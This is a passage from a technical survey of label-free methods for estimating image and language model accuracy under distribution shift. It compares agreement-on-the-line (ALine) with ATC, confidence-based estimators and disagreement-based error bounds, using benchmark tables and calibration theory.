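Baek and colleagues tested ALine-D on random subsets of their networks, averaging the results over three random draws for each subset size. The sizes ranged from the minimum of three networks to 463 for the CIFAR-10 shifts and 48 for ImageNetV2.

- On CIFAR-10.1, the error fell steeply as the first networks were added, then stayed low.
- On CIFAR-10-C fog, it was below 1.8 points even with three networks, and adding more did not reduce it.
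- On ImageNetV2, it started at about 2.5 points and fell somewhat as the collection grew.

They concluded that fewer than 15 networks are often enough when agreement-on-the-line holds. This makes the method practical for a hospital, which might be able to train a dozen networks but not several hundred.

Three networks are the minimum for solving the equations, but more are preferable. Because the three deviations sum to zero, each network's correction is −2 times the deviation of the one pair that does not include it. In the example above, B's correction depends entirely on how often A and C agree, so an error in measuring that agreement is doubled in B's estimate. The R² check is also weak with three pairs. If OOD agreement were unrelated to ID agreement and normally distributed, three pairs would still give an R² of 0.95 or more about one time in seven.

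Measurement errors of this size are realistic. An agreement of 85% measured on 2,000 images has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, or 0.034 on the probit scale, which is larger than any deviation in the example. Some of this error is common to all pairs, because they use the same images, and the fitted line absorbs it, while the rest ends up in the deviations. With more networks, each correction averages over more pairs and much of the noise cancels. This may partly explain why the smallest collections did worse on CIFAR-10.1 than on fog. CIFAR-10.1 has about 2,000 images, while *ODP-Bench* lists 50,000 for each corruption in CIFAR-10-C. With only three random draws per size, though, one unlucky draw could also have produced the difference.

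A large number of medical images can make the estimate look more precise than it is. The 85,054 OOD patches in Camelyon17 come from only ten slides, and patches from one slide share a stain and come from the same patient. A hospital would learn more from a few patches from each of many slides than from thousands of patches from ten slides.

The amount of ID data matters less. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* tested how little ID data the estimates need. On CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C (the same corruptions applied to a dataset with 100 classes), 5% of the ID data gave nearly the same estimation error as 50%. The networks had first adapted to the new data, which makes their points follow the line more closely, so networks without this adaptation may need more ID data.

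### Which networks

A user who has only one network can save checkpoints during its training and treat them as the collection. Baek and colleagues applied ALine-D to the checkpoints described earlier, from one training run on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. The MAE was 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2, compared with 1.11 and 2.06 for independently trained networks. Baek and colleagues called the checkpoint results slightly worse, though the error roughly doubled on CIFAR-10.1 and rose by three quarters on ImageNetV2. The checkpoint errors are averages over all the checkpoints, including early ones that nobody would deploy, and Baek and colleagues did not report the error for the finished network separately. Checkpoints are a reasonable choice when training more networks would take too much compute, but separate runs are probably better for a user who can do ten or so.

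Another option is to use existing networks. In one experiment, Baek and colleagues trained one new ResNet18 and combined it with 29 networks already pretrained on ImageNet. They estimated the new network's accuracy on every corruption in CIFAR-10-C at every severity level. The estimates ranked these conditions in almost the same order as the true accuracies, with a rank correlation of 0.995. A hospital could use the same approach to find out which of several scanners or staining methods reduces its network's accuracy most.

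Different architectures should make different mistakes, but mixing them did not always improve the accuracy estimate. Baek and colleagues compared 20 networks of one architecture with 20 of various architectures on CIFAR-10.1 and fog, and ten of each on fMoW, averaging over ten random draws. The mixed collections gave lower estimation errors on the two CIFAR-10 shifts but higher ones on fMoW. Three shifts are too few for a general rule, and a user without OOD labels can't tell which kind of collection suits their data.

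### Choosing among networks

A hospital may care more about which of its networks to use than about their exact accuracy. Where the accuracies follow a rising line, it can pick the network with the highest ID accuracy. ALine-S can't improve on that choice, because a rising line leaves the order of the networks unchanged. A high agreement R² is still useful as evidence that ID accuracy is a sound basis for choosing.

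ALine-D can change the order of the networks because its corrections differ between them. In the three-network example, it reduces B's distance behind C from 2.9 points to 1.5, and larger deviations could have put B first. Baek and colleagues still recommended choosing by ID accuracy. When networks' ID accuracies are within a few tenths of a point of each other, neither ID accuracy nor the estimates are likely to be precise enough to choose between them.

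If the candidates fall into groups that follow different lines, ID accuracy is not enough to choose between them, because the group with the best ID accuracy may also lose the most accuracy on the new data. The user has to fit an agreement line within each group, estimate the OOD accuracy of that group's best network, and compare the estimates. Researchers have used this approach to choose between methods of test-time adaptation.

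## Comparisons with other label-free estimators

ALine needs at least three networks, and the fourth hospital may have only one. Several other methods estimate a network's accuracy from its own outputs on unlabelled images, with much less work. Whether ALine is worth the extra work depends on how much more accurate its estimates are, and on whether its R² check identifies the shifts on which it fails.

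### The rival estimators

For an image x, a network h assigns each class k a probability hₖ(x). It predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability, written c(x) here, is its confidence. The methods that most often appear beside ALine in comparisons are these:

- Average confidence (AC) uses the mean confidence on the new images as the estimate:

  estimated Acc_OOD(h) = mean of c(x) over the OOD images

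- Difference of confidences (DOC-Feat, or DoC) starts from ID accuracy and subtracts the drop in mean confidence:

  estimated Acc_OOD(h) = Acc_ID(h) − [mean ID confidence − mean OOD confidence]

- Average thresholded confidence (ATC) finds a threshold t such that the share of ID validation images scoring below t equals the network's ID error rate. It then counts the new images above the same threshold:

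  estimated Acc_OOD(h) = share of OOD images with s(x) > t

The score s(x) is either the confidence or the negative entropy Σₖ hₖ(x) · log hₖ(x), which is highest when the network puts all its probability on one class.

- Raw agreement takes how often two networks agree on the new images as their average accuracy, without fitting a line:

  estimated average Acc_OOD of h and h′ = Agr_OOD(h, h′)

Suppose the hospital's network has 93% ID accuracy, and its mean confidence is 96% on ID patches and 88% on the new ones. AC gives an estimate of 88% accuracy on the new patches, and DOC-Feat gives 93 − (96 − 88) = 85%. For ATC, the hospital finds the score below which 7% of the ID patches fall. If 20% of the new patches fall below it, the estimate is 80%.

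Each method makes a different assumption about the new data. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) explains that average confidence must equal accuracy if the network is calibrated and the data have not shifted. A network is calibrated if predictions made with confidence p are correct a fraction p of the time. Networks calibrated on ID data are usually no longer calibrated on new data. DOC-Feat assumes that confidence falls as much as accuracy, and ATC assumes that the ID threshold still works on the new images.

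Before using these methods, researchers usually apply temperature scaling, which rescales the network's class scores by a constant chosen to bring its confidence closer to its accuracy on the ID validation set. If average confidence on that set equals accuracy, the ID terms in DOC-Feat cancel, and DOC-Feat gives the same estimate as AC.

The formula for DOC-Feat in the appendix by Baek and colleagues adds the drop in confidence instead of subtracting it, so a less confident network would get a higher accuracy estimate. This is presumably a misprint.

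*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced ATC and compared it with the other three methods. On natural shifts of ImageNet, ATC with negative entropy had an MAE of 0.80 percentage points, against 6.23 for raw agreement. On corrupted ImageNet images, the errors were much closer, at 4.89 and 6.32. ATC's errors were largest, at 7 to 18 points, when the new images showed subtypes of a class that were absent from training, but the other methods had even larger errors there.

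ATC may be useful on shifts where agreement is misleading. Liang and colleagues found that agreement overestimates accuracy when networks rely on the same spurious cue. Garg and colleagues proved that ATC stays accurate in a simple model with one reliable and one spurious feature, even as the spurious feature loses its link to the class. The proof covers only linear classifiers and assumes that the reliable feature keeps the same distribution within each class. If the range of that feature shrinks, ATC overestimates accuracy.

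Projection norm (ProjNorm), which Yaodong Yu and others proposed in 2022, ranks cases by accuracy without estimating it. The user labels the new images with the network's own predictions, trains a reference network on those labels, and measures how far apart the two networks' parameters are. A larger distance goes with lower accuracy, but the user needs labelled data from other shifts to convert a distance into an accuracy.

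### The 2022 comparison

Baek and colleagues tested ALine against four of these methods on the networks they had used to measure agreement. For the three confidence methods, they reported whichever result was better, with or without temperature scaling. This gives those methods a small advantage, because a user couldn't make that choice without OOD labels. The table gives the MAE in percentage points.

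| Shift | ALine-D | ALine-S | Raw agreement | ATC | AC | DOC-Feat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 5.98 | 1.21 | 4.51 | 3.87 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 5.42 | 4.35 | 8.23 | 7.64 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 6.70 | 1.14 | 66.2 | 11.50 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 1.45 | 1.75 | 3.47 | 1.78 | 4.47 | 3.93 |
| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 1.32 | 1.97 | 2.57 | 1.31 | 5.94 | 5.49 |
| CIFAR-10-C, saturate | 0.41 | 0.77 | 4.14 | 0.69 | 2.03 | 1.51 |
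| fMoW | 1.30 | 1.44 | 8.99 | 1.53 | 2.89 | 2.60 |
| RxRx1 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 8.69 | 2.97 | 2.46 | 0.75 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 8.31 | 6.79 | 11.93 | 13.30 | 13.57 |
| iWildCam | 4.95 | 6.01 | 7.35 | 12.12 | 4.46 | 5.02 |

ALine-D had the lowest error, or tied for it, on seven of the ten shifts, but its lead over ATC was small where the agreement line fit well. Over the first eight shifts, the errors average 1.48 points for ALine-D and 1.87 for ATC. Most of that difference comes from RxRx1, without which the averages are 1.65 and 1.72.

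The average AC error of 66.2 points on ImageNetV2 looks wrong. An error that large would mean that the networks' confidence bore almost no relation to their accuracy, whereas Garg and colleagues measured an AC error of 6.02 points on natural shifts of ImageNet after temperature scaling. AC was clearly weak in both studies, but the 66.2 figure is not good evidence of how large its error is.

ATC's estimates were worst for networks with low accuracy, while ALine-D's were about as accurate for poor networks as for good ones. Baek and colleagues suggest that this is because ALine uses the whole collection for each estimate, whereas ATC uses only the network in question. The errors in the table are averages over whole collections, which include many networks nobody would deploy. A hospital that only wants an estimate for its best network would probably find a smaller gap between ATC and ALine-D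 than these averages show.

Camelyon17 and iWildCam are the two shifts without a strong linear trend in accuracy. ALine-D's errors on them were about five points, less than half of ATC's. Baek and colleagues remarked that ALine-D beat earlier methods even where accuracy does not follow a line, although AC was slightly better on iWildCam. The linear trend probably contributes little to these results, since raw agreement had a lower error on Camelyon17 than ALine-S, which relies on the line alone. The useful information seems to be how often each network agrees with the others on the new images, which ALine-D uses and ALine-S does not.

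Baek and colleagues also ran ProjNorm in their CIFAR-10-C experiment with the single new ResNet18. ProjNorm's rank correlation with the true accuracies was 0.98, against 0.995 for ALine-D, and its R² was 0.973, against 0.974. At least on this benchmark, ProjNorm is therefore about as good as ALine-D for identifying which conditions lower a network's accuracy most.

### The 2024 comparison on foundation models

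*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* repeated the comparison with fine-tuned foundation models. Its image classifiers were linear heads on CLIP features, and its language models were versions of GPT, OPT and Llama. The heads started from different random weights, which is important for these models.

The errors are mean absolute percentage errors (MAPE), which are relative to the true value. An estimate that is four points too high has an error of 5% if the true accuracy is 80%, but 10% if the true accuracy is 40%. These figures therefore can't be compared with the 2022 ones, and they give extra weight to shifts on which models do badly.

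| Shift | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | AC | DOC-Feat | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (filtered) | 5.44 | 4.73 | 6.90 | 11.49 | 11.91 | 17.39 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.95 | 1.99 | 2.60 | 4.93 | 5.36 | 16.95 |
| CIFAR-100-C (filtered) | 7.17 | 6.79 | 8.18 | 17.58 | 14.96 | 17.66 |
| ImageNet-C (filtered) | 15.03 | 14.17 | 15.90 | 22.83 | 13.42 | 32.27 |
| ImageNetV2 | 8.44 | 8.43 | 3.02 | 15.53 | 8.43 | 22.21 |
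| fMoW | 14.26 | 7.29 | 12.17 | 19.87 | 8.76 | 141.31 |
| OfficeHome, art | 17.78 | 13.94 | 38.52 | 19.68 | 44.40 | 40.60 |
| OfficeHome, clip art | 14.04 | 11.70 | 33.81 | 14.97 | 28.77 | 33.44 |
| OfficeHome, product | 14.64 | 11.78 | 84.18 | 63.05 | 75.44 | 39.88 |
| OfficeHome, real | 12.65 | 10.18 | 27.72 | 21.85 | 28.85 | 36.20 |
| SQuAD-Shifts, Reddit | 3.61 | 3.48 | 19.06 | 30.94 | 9.18 | 26.56 |
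| SQuAD-Shifts, Amazon | 3.61 | 4.93 | 24.35 | 34.93 | 7.31 | 26.46 |
| SQuAD-Shifts, New York Times | 1.64 | 1.75 | 4.01 | 25.96 | 2.80 | 23.46 |
| SQuAD-Shifts, new Wikipedia | 6.33 | 6.58 | 5.18 | 25.96 | 7.50 | 25.24 |
| MNLI Mismatched | 0.55 | 0.41 | 12.00 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| SNLI | 2.90 | 2.10 | 6.30 | 3.80 | 8.40 | 2.50 |

OfficeHome contains images of 65 kinds of everyday object in four visual styles. SQuAD-Shifts tests reading comprehension on new sources of text, and the datasets in the last two rows test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. "Filtered" averages leave out corruptions with a low agreement R².

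ALine-S beat all four competing methods in 13 of the 16 rows, and ALine-D did so in 10. The gains were largest on OfficeHome and reading comprehension. On the Amazon reviews, ALine-D had an error of 3.61%, compared with 7.31% for DOC-Feat, the best competing method there, and 24.35% for ATC.

The confidence methods were not designed for reading comprehension and have no simple version for the F1 score, so the paper used them to estimate how often a model's answer exactly matches the reference. It is unclear whether ALine's figures in the reading-comprehension rows are also for exact matches. If they are for F1, which is usually higher, the same error in points would give ALine a lower percentage error.

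ATC clearly outperformed ALine-D on ImageNetV2, with an error of 3.02% against 8.44%. It also did better on this shift in a 2022 comparison that used very different networks. A user whose data resemble a careful reproduction of ImageNet has good reason to prefer ATC.

The same paper compared ALine-D with ProjNorm on language models. ALine-D's estimates correlated much more strongly with the true scores, at 0.98 on both the Amazon and Reddit passages, compared with 0.64 and 0.79 for ProjNorm.

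### Where the agreement line fits poorly

The main comparison leaves out twelve shifts with an agreement R² of 0.95 or less. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* reports the errors on these shifts separately, also as MAPE. The table below omits AC and DOC-Feat, which did worse than ATC on all twelve.

| Shift | Agreement R² | ALine-D | ALine-S | Raw agreement | ATC |
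|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, Gaussian noise | 0.85 | 65.59 | 56.67 | 41.85 | 42.77 |
| CIFAR-10-C, glass blur | 0.89 | 44.24 | 44.97 | 31.24 | 33.58 |
| CIFAR-10-C, shot noise | 0.89 | 45.02 | 37.60 | 27.70 | 28.25 |
| CIFAR-10-C, speckle noise | 0.90 | 36.67 | 30.13 | 23.45 | 22.72 |
| CIFAR-100-C, Gaussian noise | 0.93 | 34.98 | 32.21 | 28.88 | 21.18 |
| CIFAR-100-C, glass blur | 0.93 | 66.03 | 63.45 | 42.41 | 25.47 |
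| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise | 0.89 | 50.10 | 47.26 | 73.47 | 13.21 |
| ImageNet-C, glass blur | 0.87 | 74.20 | 71.84 | 100.32 | 15.97 |
| ImageNet-C, impulse noise | 0.88 | 62.86 | 59.68 | 87.83 | 16.54 |
| ImageNet-C, shot noise | 0.88 | 53.89 | 51.12 | 78.37 | 14.66 |
| iWildCam | 0.85 | 22.05 | 25.29 | 46.42 | 37.25 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.59 | 10.14 | 6.44 | 13.26 | 6.46 |

ATC had a lower error than ALine-D on every shift except iWildCam. The gap was widest on ImageNet-C, where ATC's errors were 13% to 17% and ALine-D's were 50% to 74%. The 2022 remark that ALine-D also predicts better where the linear trend fails therefore did not hold for foundation models. That remark was based on two datasets, and ATC now had the lower error on one of them, Camelyon17.

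### How well R² works as a warning

The cut-off of 0.95 worked well as a yes-or-no test in this comparison. ALine-D's error was below 18% on every row that passed, and above 20% on 11 of the 12 shifts that failed. But three of the passing rows are averages over many corruptions, which could hide larger errors on individual corruptions.

R² did not predict the size of the error among the shifts that failed. Glass blur on CIFAR-100-C had an R² of 0.93 and an error of 66%, while Camelyon17 had an R² of 0.59 and an error of 10%. Across the eleven failed shifts other than Camelyon17, the correlation between R² and ALine-D's error was −0.06. A user without a fixed cut-off might well accept an R² of 0.93, since it would be considered excellent in most fields.

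This is less surprising because a tight agreement line can still be far from the accuracy line, as on CIFAR-10.2. R² also depends on how varied the networks are. Suppose the agreements deviate from the line with a standard deviation of 0.05 on the probit scale. If the values on the line have a standard deviation of 0.5, R² is 0.99. If the networks are all about equally good and the values on the line have a standard deviation of only 0.1, R² falls to 0.80, although the points are just as close to the line.

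A hospital with a dozen similar networks could therefore get a false alarm. It can reduce this risk by adding networks trained for less time, as the foundation-model study did to spread out ID performance. But a wider spread also makes the test easier to pass, so a cut-off of 0.95 is not equally strict for every collection.

Passing the test does not guarantee a small error either. All four OfficeHome shifts passed, with ALine-D errors of 13% to 18%. Even a 10% error can matter. If a tumour classifier is 80% accurate but the estimate is 88%, the hospital would expect 12 mistakes per hundred patches and get 20.

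### What filtering does to the averages

Excluding shifts with a low R² before averaging changes how the methods rank. The filter removed four of the 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. On the remaining 15, the average error was 5.44% for ALine-D, 4.73% for ALine-S and 6.90% for ATC. With all 19 included, the averages are about 14.4%, 12.6% and 12.1%, so ATC goes from the highest error of the three to the lowest. On CIFAR-100-C, restoring the two excluded corruptions also moves ATC ahead of ALine-D, with average errors of about 9.8% and 11.7% respectively.

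The filter is legitimate because it needs no OOD labels and a careful user would apply it too. The filtered figures measure ALine's accuracy only on shifts that pass its own check. They don't show which method is better overall, because ATC gives an estimate for every shift and ALine gives none for some of the hardest.

A user can also combine the two methods, using ALine-S where R² is above 0.95 and ATC elsewhere. On CIFAR-10-C this would give an average error of about 10.4%, lower than either method alone, but the ATC estimates on the four excluded corruptions would still be off by 23% to 43%. When R² is low on shifts like these, labelling a few hundred images is much better than switching estimators.

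Averages can mislead even without a filter. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) points out that when a detector works well in most test conditions, those conditions dominate the MAE, so an estimator can score well while failing in the few conditions where the detector does badly. The paper therefore also computes the estimation error separately for different ranges of the true error rate. Comparing ALine and ATC this way would be more useful to a hospital than another overall average, because a hospital most needs a good estimate when its network is failing.

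### Newer estimators

A search of arXiv found no comparison from 2025 or 2026 that ranks ALine. *ALSA* (2025) tests a new estimator on datasets including CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2 and ImageNetV2. It compares the estimator with five other methods, including AC, DoC, ATC and confidence optimal transport (COT), but not with ALine. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes COT as measuring how much the network's probabilities on the new images would have to change to match the class proportions in the ID data. COT assumes that the new images have the same class proportions.

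ALine is missing from comparisons of methods that need only one network, perhaps because it needs several. Its current rank is unknown, and the competing methods have improved since 2022. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) tests versions of DoC and ATC that treat each class separately. In one set of shifts, this lowered DoC's MAE from 20.1 to 2.8, although it sometimes made ATC's estimates slightly worse.

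### A bound instead of an estimate

A hospital deciding whether a network is safe to use may care less about the most likely accuracy than about how low it could be. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use disagreement to answer that question. They define the disagreement discrepancy between two classifiers as their disagreement on OOD data minus their disagreement on ID data:

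Δ(h, h′) = Dis_OOD(h, h′) − Dis_ID(h, h′)

The correct labels can take the place of h′. A network's disagreement with them is its error rate, so its OOD error equals its ID error plus Δ(h, y). This discrepancy is unknown, because the OOD labels are missing. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the network on ID data and disagree with it as much as possible on OOD data. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the correct labels, then with probability at least 1 − δ

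OOD error ≤ ID error + Δ(h, h′) + √[(n_ID + 4n_OOD) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_ID · n_OOD)]

where the last term allows for sampling error in n_ID and n_OOD images.

Suppose the hospital's network has an ID error of 7%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of ID patches and 22% of new ones, a discrepancy of 20 points. With 10,000 patches from each source and δ = 0.01, the last term adds 3.4 points, so the error is at most 30.4% and the accuracy at least 69.6%. With only 68 new images, as in some of Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, the last term would exceed 18 points.

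The critic must be a simple classifier, or it could disagree with the network on every new image and the bound would be useless. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear functions of the network's internal features or its class scores. The bound relies on the assumption that the correct labels are no worse for the network than the worst case a linear critic can find.

They compared the bound with four other estimators on eleven image datasets but did not include ALine. In the table, coverage is the share of cases in which a method did not overestimate accuracy, and the last column gives the average overestimate in the remaining cases.

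| Method | MAE (points) | Coverage | Average overestimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 10.6 | 12% | 11.8 |
| DoC | 10.5 | 17% | 12.2 |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 |
| COT | 6.9 | 26% | 8.5 |
| Bound, from features | 28.1 | 100% | 0.0 |
| Bound, from class scores | 15.0 | 99% | 0.1 |
| Bound, from class scores, without the sampling term | 8.3 | 76% | 7.2 |

An estimator that overestimated accuracy as often as it underestimated it would have a coverage of about 50%. ATC, the most accurate of the four, overestimated accuracy in 70% of cases, and its overestimates grew as true accuracy fell. ALine probably has the same tendency, since the agreement line gave a higher figure than the accuracy line on all six strong shifts that Baek and colleagues measured.

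A user could instead subtract a safety margin from an ordinary accuracy estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg tested this by choosing the margin on all but one dataset and applying it to the one left out. The adjusted estimators fell somewhat short of the intended coverage, and their mean absolute error rose above that of the bound.

Rosenfeld and Garg also criticise existing estimators, including ALine, for giving no signal of when a particular estimate is reliable. This criticism is overstated for ALine, because its R² check gives a rough signal of reliability. But their bound addresses a weakness that the check can miss. Networks that share a mistake agree with each other, which raises an ALine estimate, whereas the critic is trained to find a plausible way the network could be wrong.

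The bound is less reliable for networks trained to make ID and OOD images hard to tell apart, a common technique for adapting to new data. A critic that agrees with the network on one source and disagrees on the other could be used to tell the two sources apart, so this training keeps the critic from finding a large discrepancy. For such networks, the bound computed from class scores held in 75% of cases, down from 99%. The bound computed from features still held in every case, but it was on average 19 points from the true error.

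## Theory: when accuracy and agreement follow the same line

ALine works only if the agreement between networks follows the same line as their accuracy. Measurements on known shifts show that this often happens. A hospital with a new kind of slide has to guess whether its own shift resembles those, and knowing why the lines match could help it guess better. Theorists have partly explained the match, starting with the simpler case without a shift.

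### Disagreement and error without a shift

Suppose two networks each misclassify 10% of the test images. They can disagree on anywhere from 0% of the images, if they make exactly the same mistakes, to 20%, if they never err on the same image. In 2020, Nakkiran and Bansal reported that when two networks of the same architecture train on separate sets of images, their disagreement rate is usually close to their error rate, which would be about 10% here.

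Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found nearly the same result for networks trained on the same images. These networks differ only in their random starting weights or the order of the training images, so one might expect them to disagree much less. The table shows results for ResNet18 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, averaged over 100 networks per row. The last column gives a measure of calibration, explained below.

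| What differs between training runs | Test error | Disagreement | Gap (points) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 1.2 | 0.044 |
| Images only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 1.3 | 0.049 |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 3.0 | 0.098 |
| Order of images only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 3.3 | 0.101 |

Networks trained on the same images disagree with each other somewhat less often than they make mistakes. Using their agreement as an estimate of accuracy would therefore overestimate accuracy by about three percentage points, even without distribution shift.

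Nakkiran and Bansal found that disagreement exceeds error on many images and falls below it on many others. These differences roughly cancel out, so the averages are nearly equal. This rules out the explanation that every image is either so easy that all networks get it right or so hard that they all guess at random, since error and disagreement would then be equal on each image.

### The calibration condition

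Jiang and colleagues proved that this cancellation follows from calibration. Imagine training a network many times, and let qₖ(x) be the share of these runs that predict class k for image x. Treat the whole set of runs as one classifier, an ensemble, that gives class k the probability qₖ(x). It has class-wise calibration if, for every class k and every value q,

P[y = k | qₖ(x) = q] = q

So if 90% of the runs call a certain group of patches tumour, 90% of those patches must really contain tumour.

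The proof is short for two classes. Take all images for which a share q of the runs predict tumour. Two randomly chosen runs disagree on such an image if one predicts tumour and the other doesn't, which has probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

By calibration, a fraction q of these images contain tumour, and a random run misses the tumour with probability 1 − q. The other 1 − q have no tumour, and a random run gets them wrong with probability q. The expected error is therefore also

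q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

Within each group of examples, the true labels have the same proportions as the runs' predictions, so comparing a run with the label is like comparing it with another run. For example, when 90% of runs predict one class and 10% predict the other, expected disagreement and expected error are both 18%. The two are equal in every group, so they are also equal over the whole dataset.

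A weaker condition is enough, in which calibration holds on average over the classes instead of for each class separately. Jiang and colleagues measured departures from it by the class-aggregated calibration error (CACE), which adds up the differences between the two sides of the calibration equation over all values of q. They proved that

|expected disagreement − expected error| ≤ CACE

The last column of the table gives this error for ensembles of 100 networks. It is about three to four times the actual gap in every row, so the bound holds but is loose. It correctly ranks the two settings with different training images ahead of the two with shared images.

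The theorem concerns averages over all possible runs, yet in practice a single pair of networks is enough. Jiang and colleagues found this surprising because an ensemble of two networks is badly calibrated, with a CACE above 0.42 in all four settings. Disagreement must vary very little from pair to pair, and their theorem does not explain why.

### The objection that calibration fails under shift

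The proof does not require the test images to come from the same source as the training images. If an ensemble is calibrated on the fourth hospital's slides, disagreement equals error there too. Jiang and colleagues tried this on PACS, which has seven classes of object in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained networks on one style and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement was close to error except from photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs.

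Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, objected that using the theorem this way is circular. Knowing that the ensemble is calibrated on new data requires labels, and with labels one could measure accuracy directly. Without them, one has to assume that calibration carries over from the old data.

They tested that assumption with 25 Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. They began with the images on which the networks disagreed least, gradually added images with more disagreement, and measured calibration at each stage. Calibration worsened by all three measures as disagreement grew, both on CIFAR-10 and on the shifted dataset CINIC-10, where it was also worse overall. They saw the same pattern on ImageNet and PACS. The bound is therefore weakest when networks disagree a lot, which is when a user most needs it.

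This is a sound objection to calibration as a guarantee. Jiang and colleagues accepted the point about circularity and added it as a caveat in their final version. But Kirsch and Gal's experiment also supports the empirical finding. As they added images on which the models disagreed more, the error rose almost linearly with disagreement and the gap between the two levelled off, although calibration kept getting worse. They concluded that calibration does not explain this pattern.

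An ensemble can be badly calibrated and still have a disagreement close to its error. CACE adds up the size of every deviation from calibration, but the gap between disagreement and error depends on a weighted sum of the deviations, in which positive and negative ones can cancel.

### Why the agreement line asks for less

ALine doesn't need disagreement to equal error on either dataset. To see what it does need, ignore the probit transform for a moment and suppose that accuracies and agreements follow one line with slope a and intercept b. For a pair of networks with average accuracies Acc_ID and Acc_OOD,

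Acc_OOD = a · Acc_ID + b

Agr_OOD = a · Agr_ID + b

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the intercept:

Agr_OOD − Acc_OOD = a · (Agr_ID − Acc_ID)

When accuracy and agreement follow the same line, the gap between them on OOD data must equal the slope times the gap on ID data. If two networks are each 90% accurate on ID data and agree on 94% of it, the ID gap is four points. With a slope of 0.8, the OOD gap should be 3.2 points. If the line is fitted to probit-transformed values, the same equation holds for those values, and ALine-D uses it to estimate a pair's OOD accuracy from its OOD agreement.

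An ensemble that is calibrated on both datasets satisfies the equation trivially, because both gaps are zero. Baek and colleagues found matching lines in cases where the gaps are not zero, such as networks with different architectures and checkpoints from a single training run. As they noted, calibration can't explain those cases.

An explanation of why accuracy and agreement follow the same line has to account for both the accuracy line and the gap between each pair of models' agreement and their average accuracy. If accuracies follow a line, and the distribution shift multiplies every pair's gap by the slope of that line, then agreements follow the same line.

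### Why accuracies might follow a line

Recht and colleagues proposed an early explanation in 2018. Suppose the old and new test sets both contain easy and hard images, but in different proportions, and a model's accuracy on hard images is a linear function of its accuracy on easy ones. Its accuracy on each test set is then a linear function of its accuracy on easy images, so the two test accuracies are linear functions of each other. They meant this to illustrate how a small shift can produce a line.

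It produces a line on ordinary axes, whereas real accuracies fit a line better after the probit transform. The same team's later work on ImageNet replaced the two groups with a continuous scale, on which each image has a hardness and each model a skill. Suppose, for instance, that a model of skill s classifies an image of hardness t correctly with probability Φ(s − t), and that hardness is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation v. The model's accuracy is then

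Acc = Φ((s − m) / √(1 + v²))

so its probit accuracy is a linear function of its skill. On new data with a different mean and standard deviation of hardness, the same is true with different constants, which gives a probit line with a slope and an intercept. Miller and colleagues pointed out that it is unclear what hardness corresponds to in real images.

### The Gaussian theorem

Miller and colleagues instead derived the line from assumptions about the inputs. They assumed two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Inputs of class y follow a multivariate normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance Σ, so the two classes form clouds of the same shape on opposite sides of the origin. A linear classifier has a weight vector θ and predicts the sign of θᵀx.

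The classifier is right when y · θᵀx is positive. This quantity is normal with mean θᵀμ and variance θᵀΣθ, so

Acc_ID(θ) = Φ(θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ))

Now let the shift multiply the class means by α and every standard deviation by γ, so that the covariance becomes γ²Σ. The classifier stays the same, and its accuracy becomes

Acc_OOD(θ) = Φ(α · θᵀμ / (γ · √(θᵀΣθ)))

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both equations gives

Φ⁻¹(Acc_OOD(θ)) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(Acc_ID(θ))

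The factor α/γ does not depend on θ, so every linear classifier lies on the same line through the origin. If the class means move 30% closer to the origin and the spread stays the same, the slope is 0.7. A classifier with 95% ID accuracy then has 87.5% OOD accuracy, and one with 80% has 72%.

Miller and colleagues stated the theorem for clouds that are equally wide in all directions (Σ = σ²I), but let the class mean also move by a distance β in a random direction. In a space of d dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given θ if d is large. With probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction is therefore within

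(β / (γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

of the line on the probit scale. They simulated this with d = 100,000, α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ ≈ 0.03. For those values and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.14, or about three percentage points for a classifier with 95% ID accuracy. The linear classifiers in the simulation followed the predicted line closely. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests followed it too, although the theorem does not cover them.

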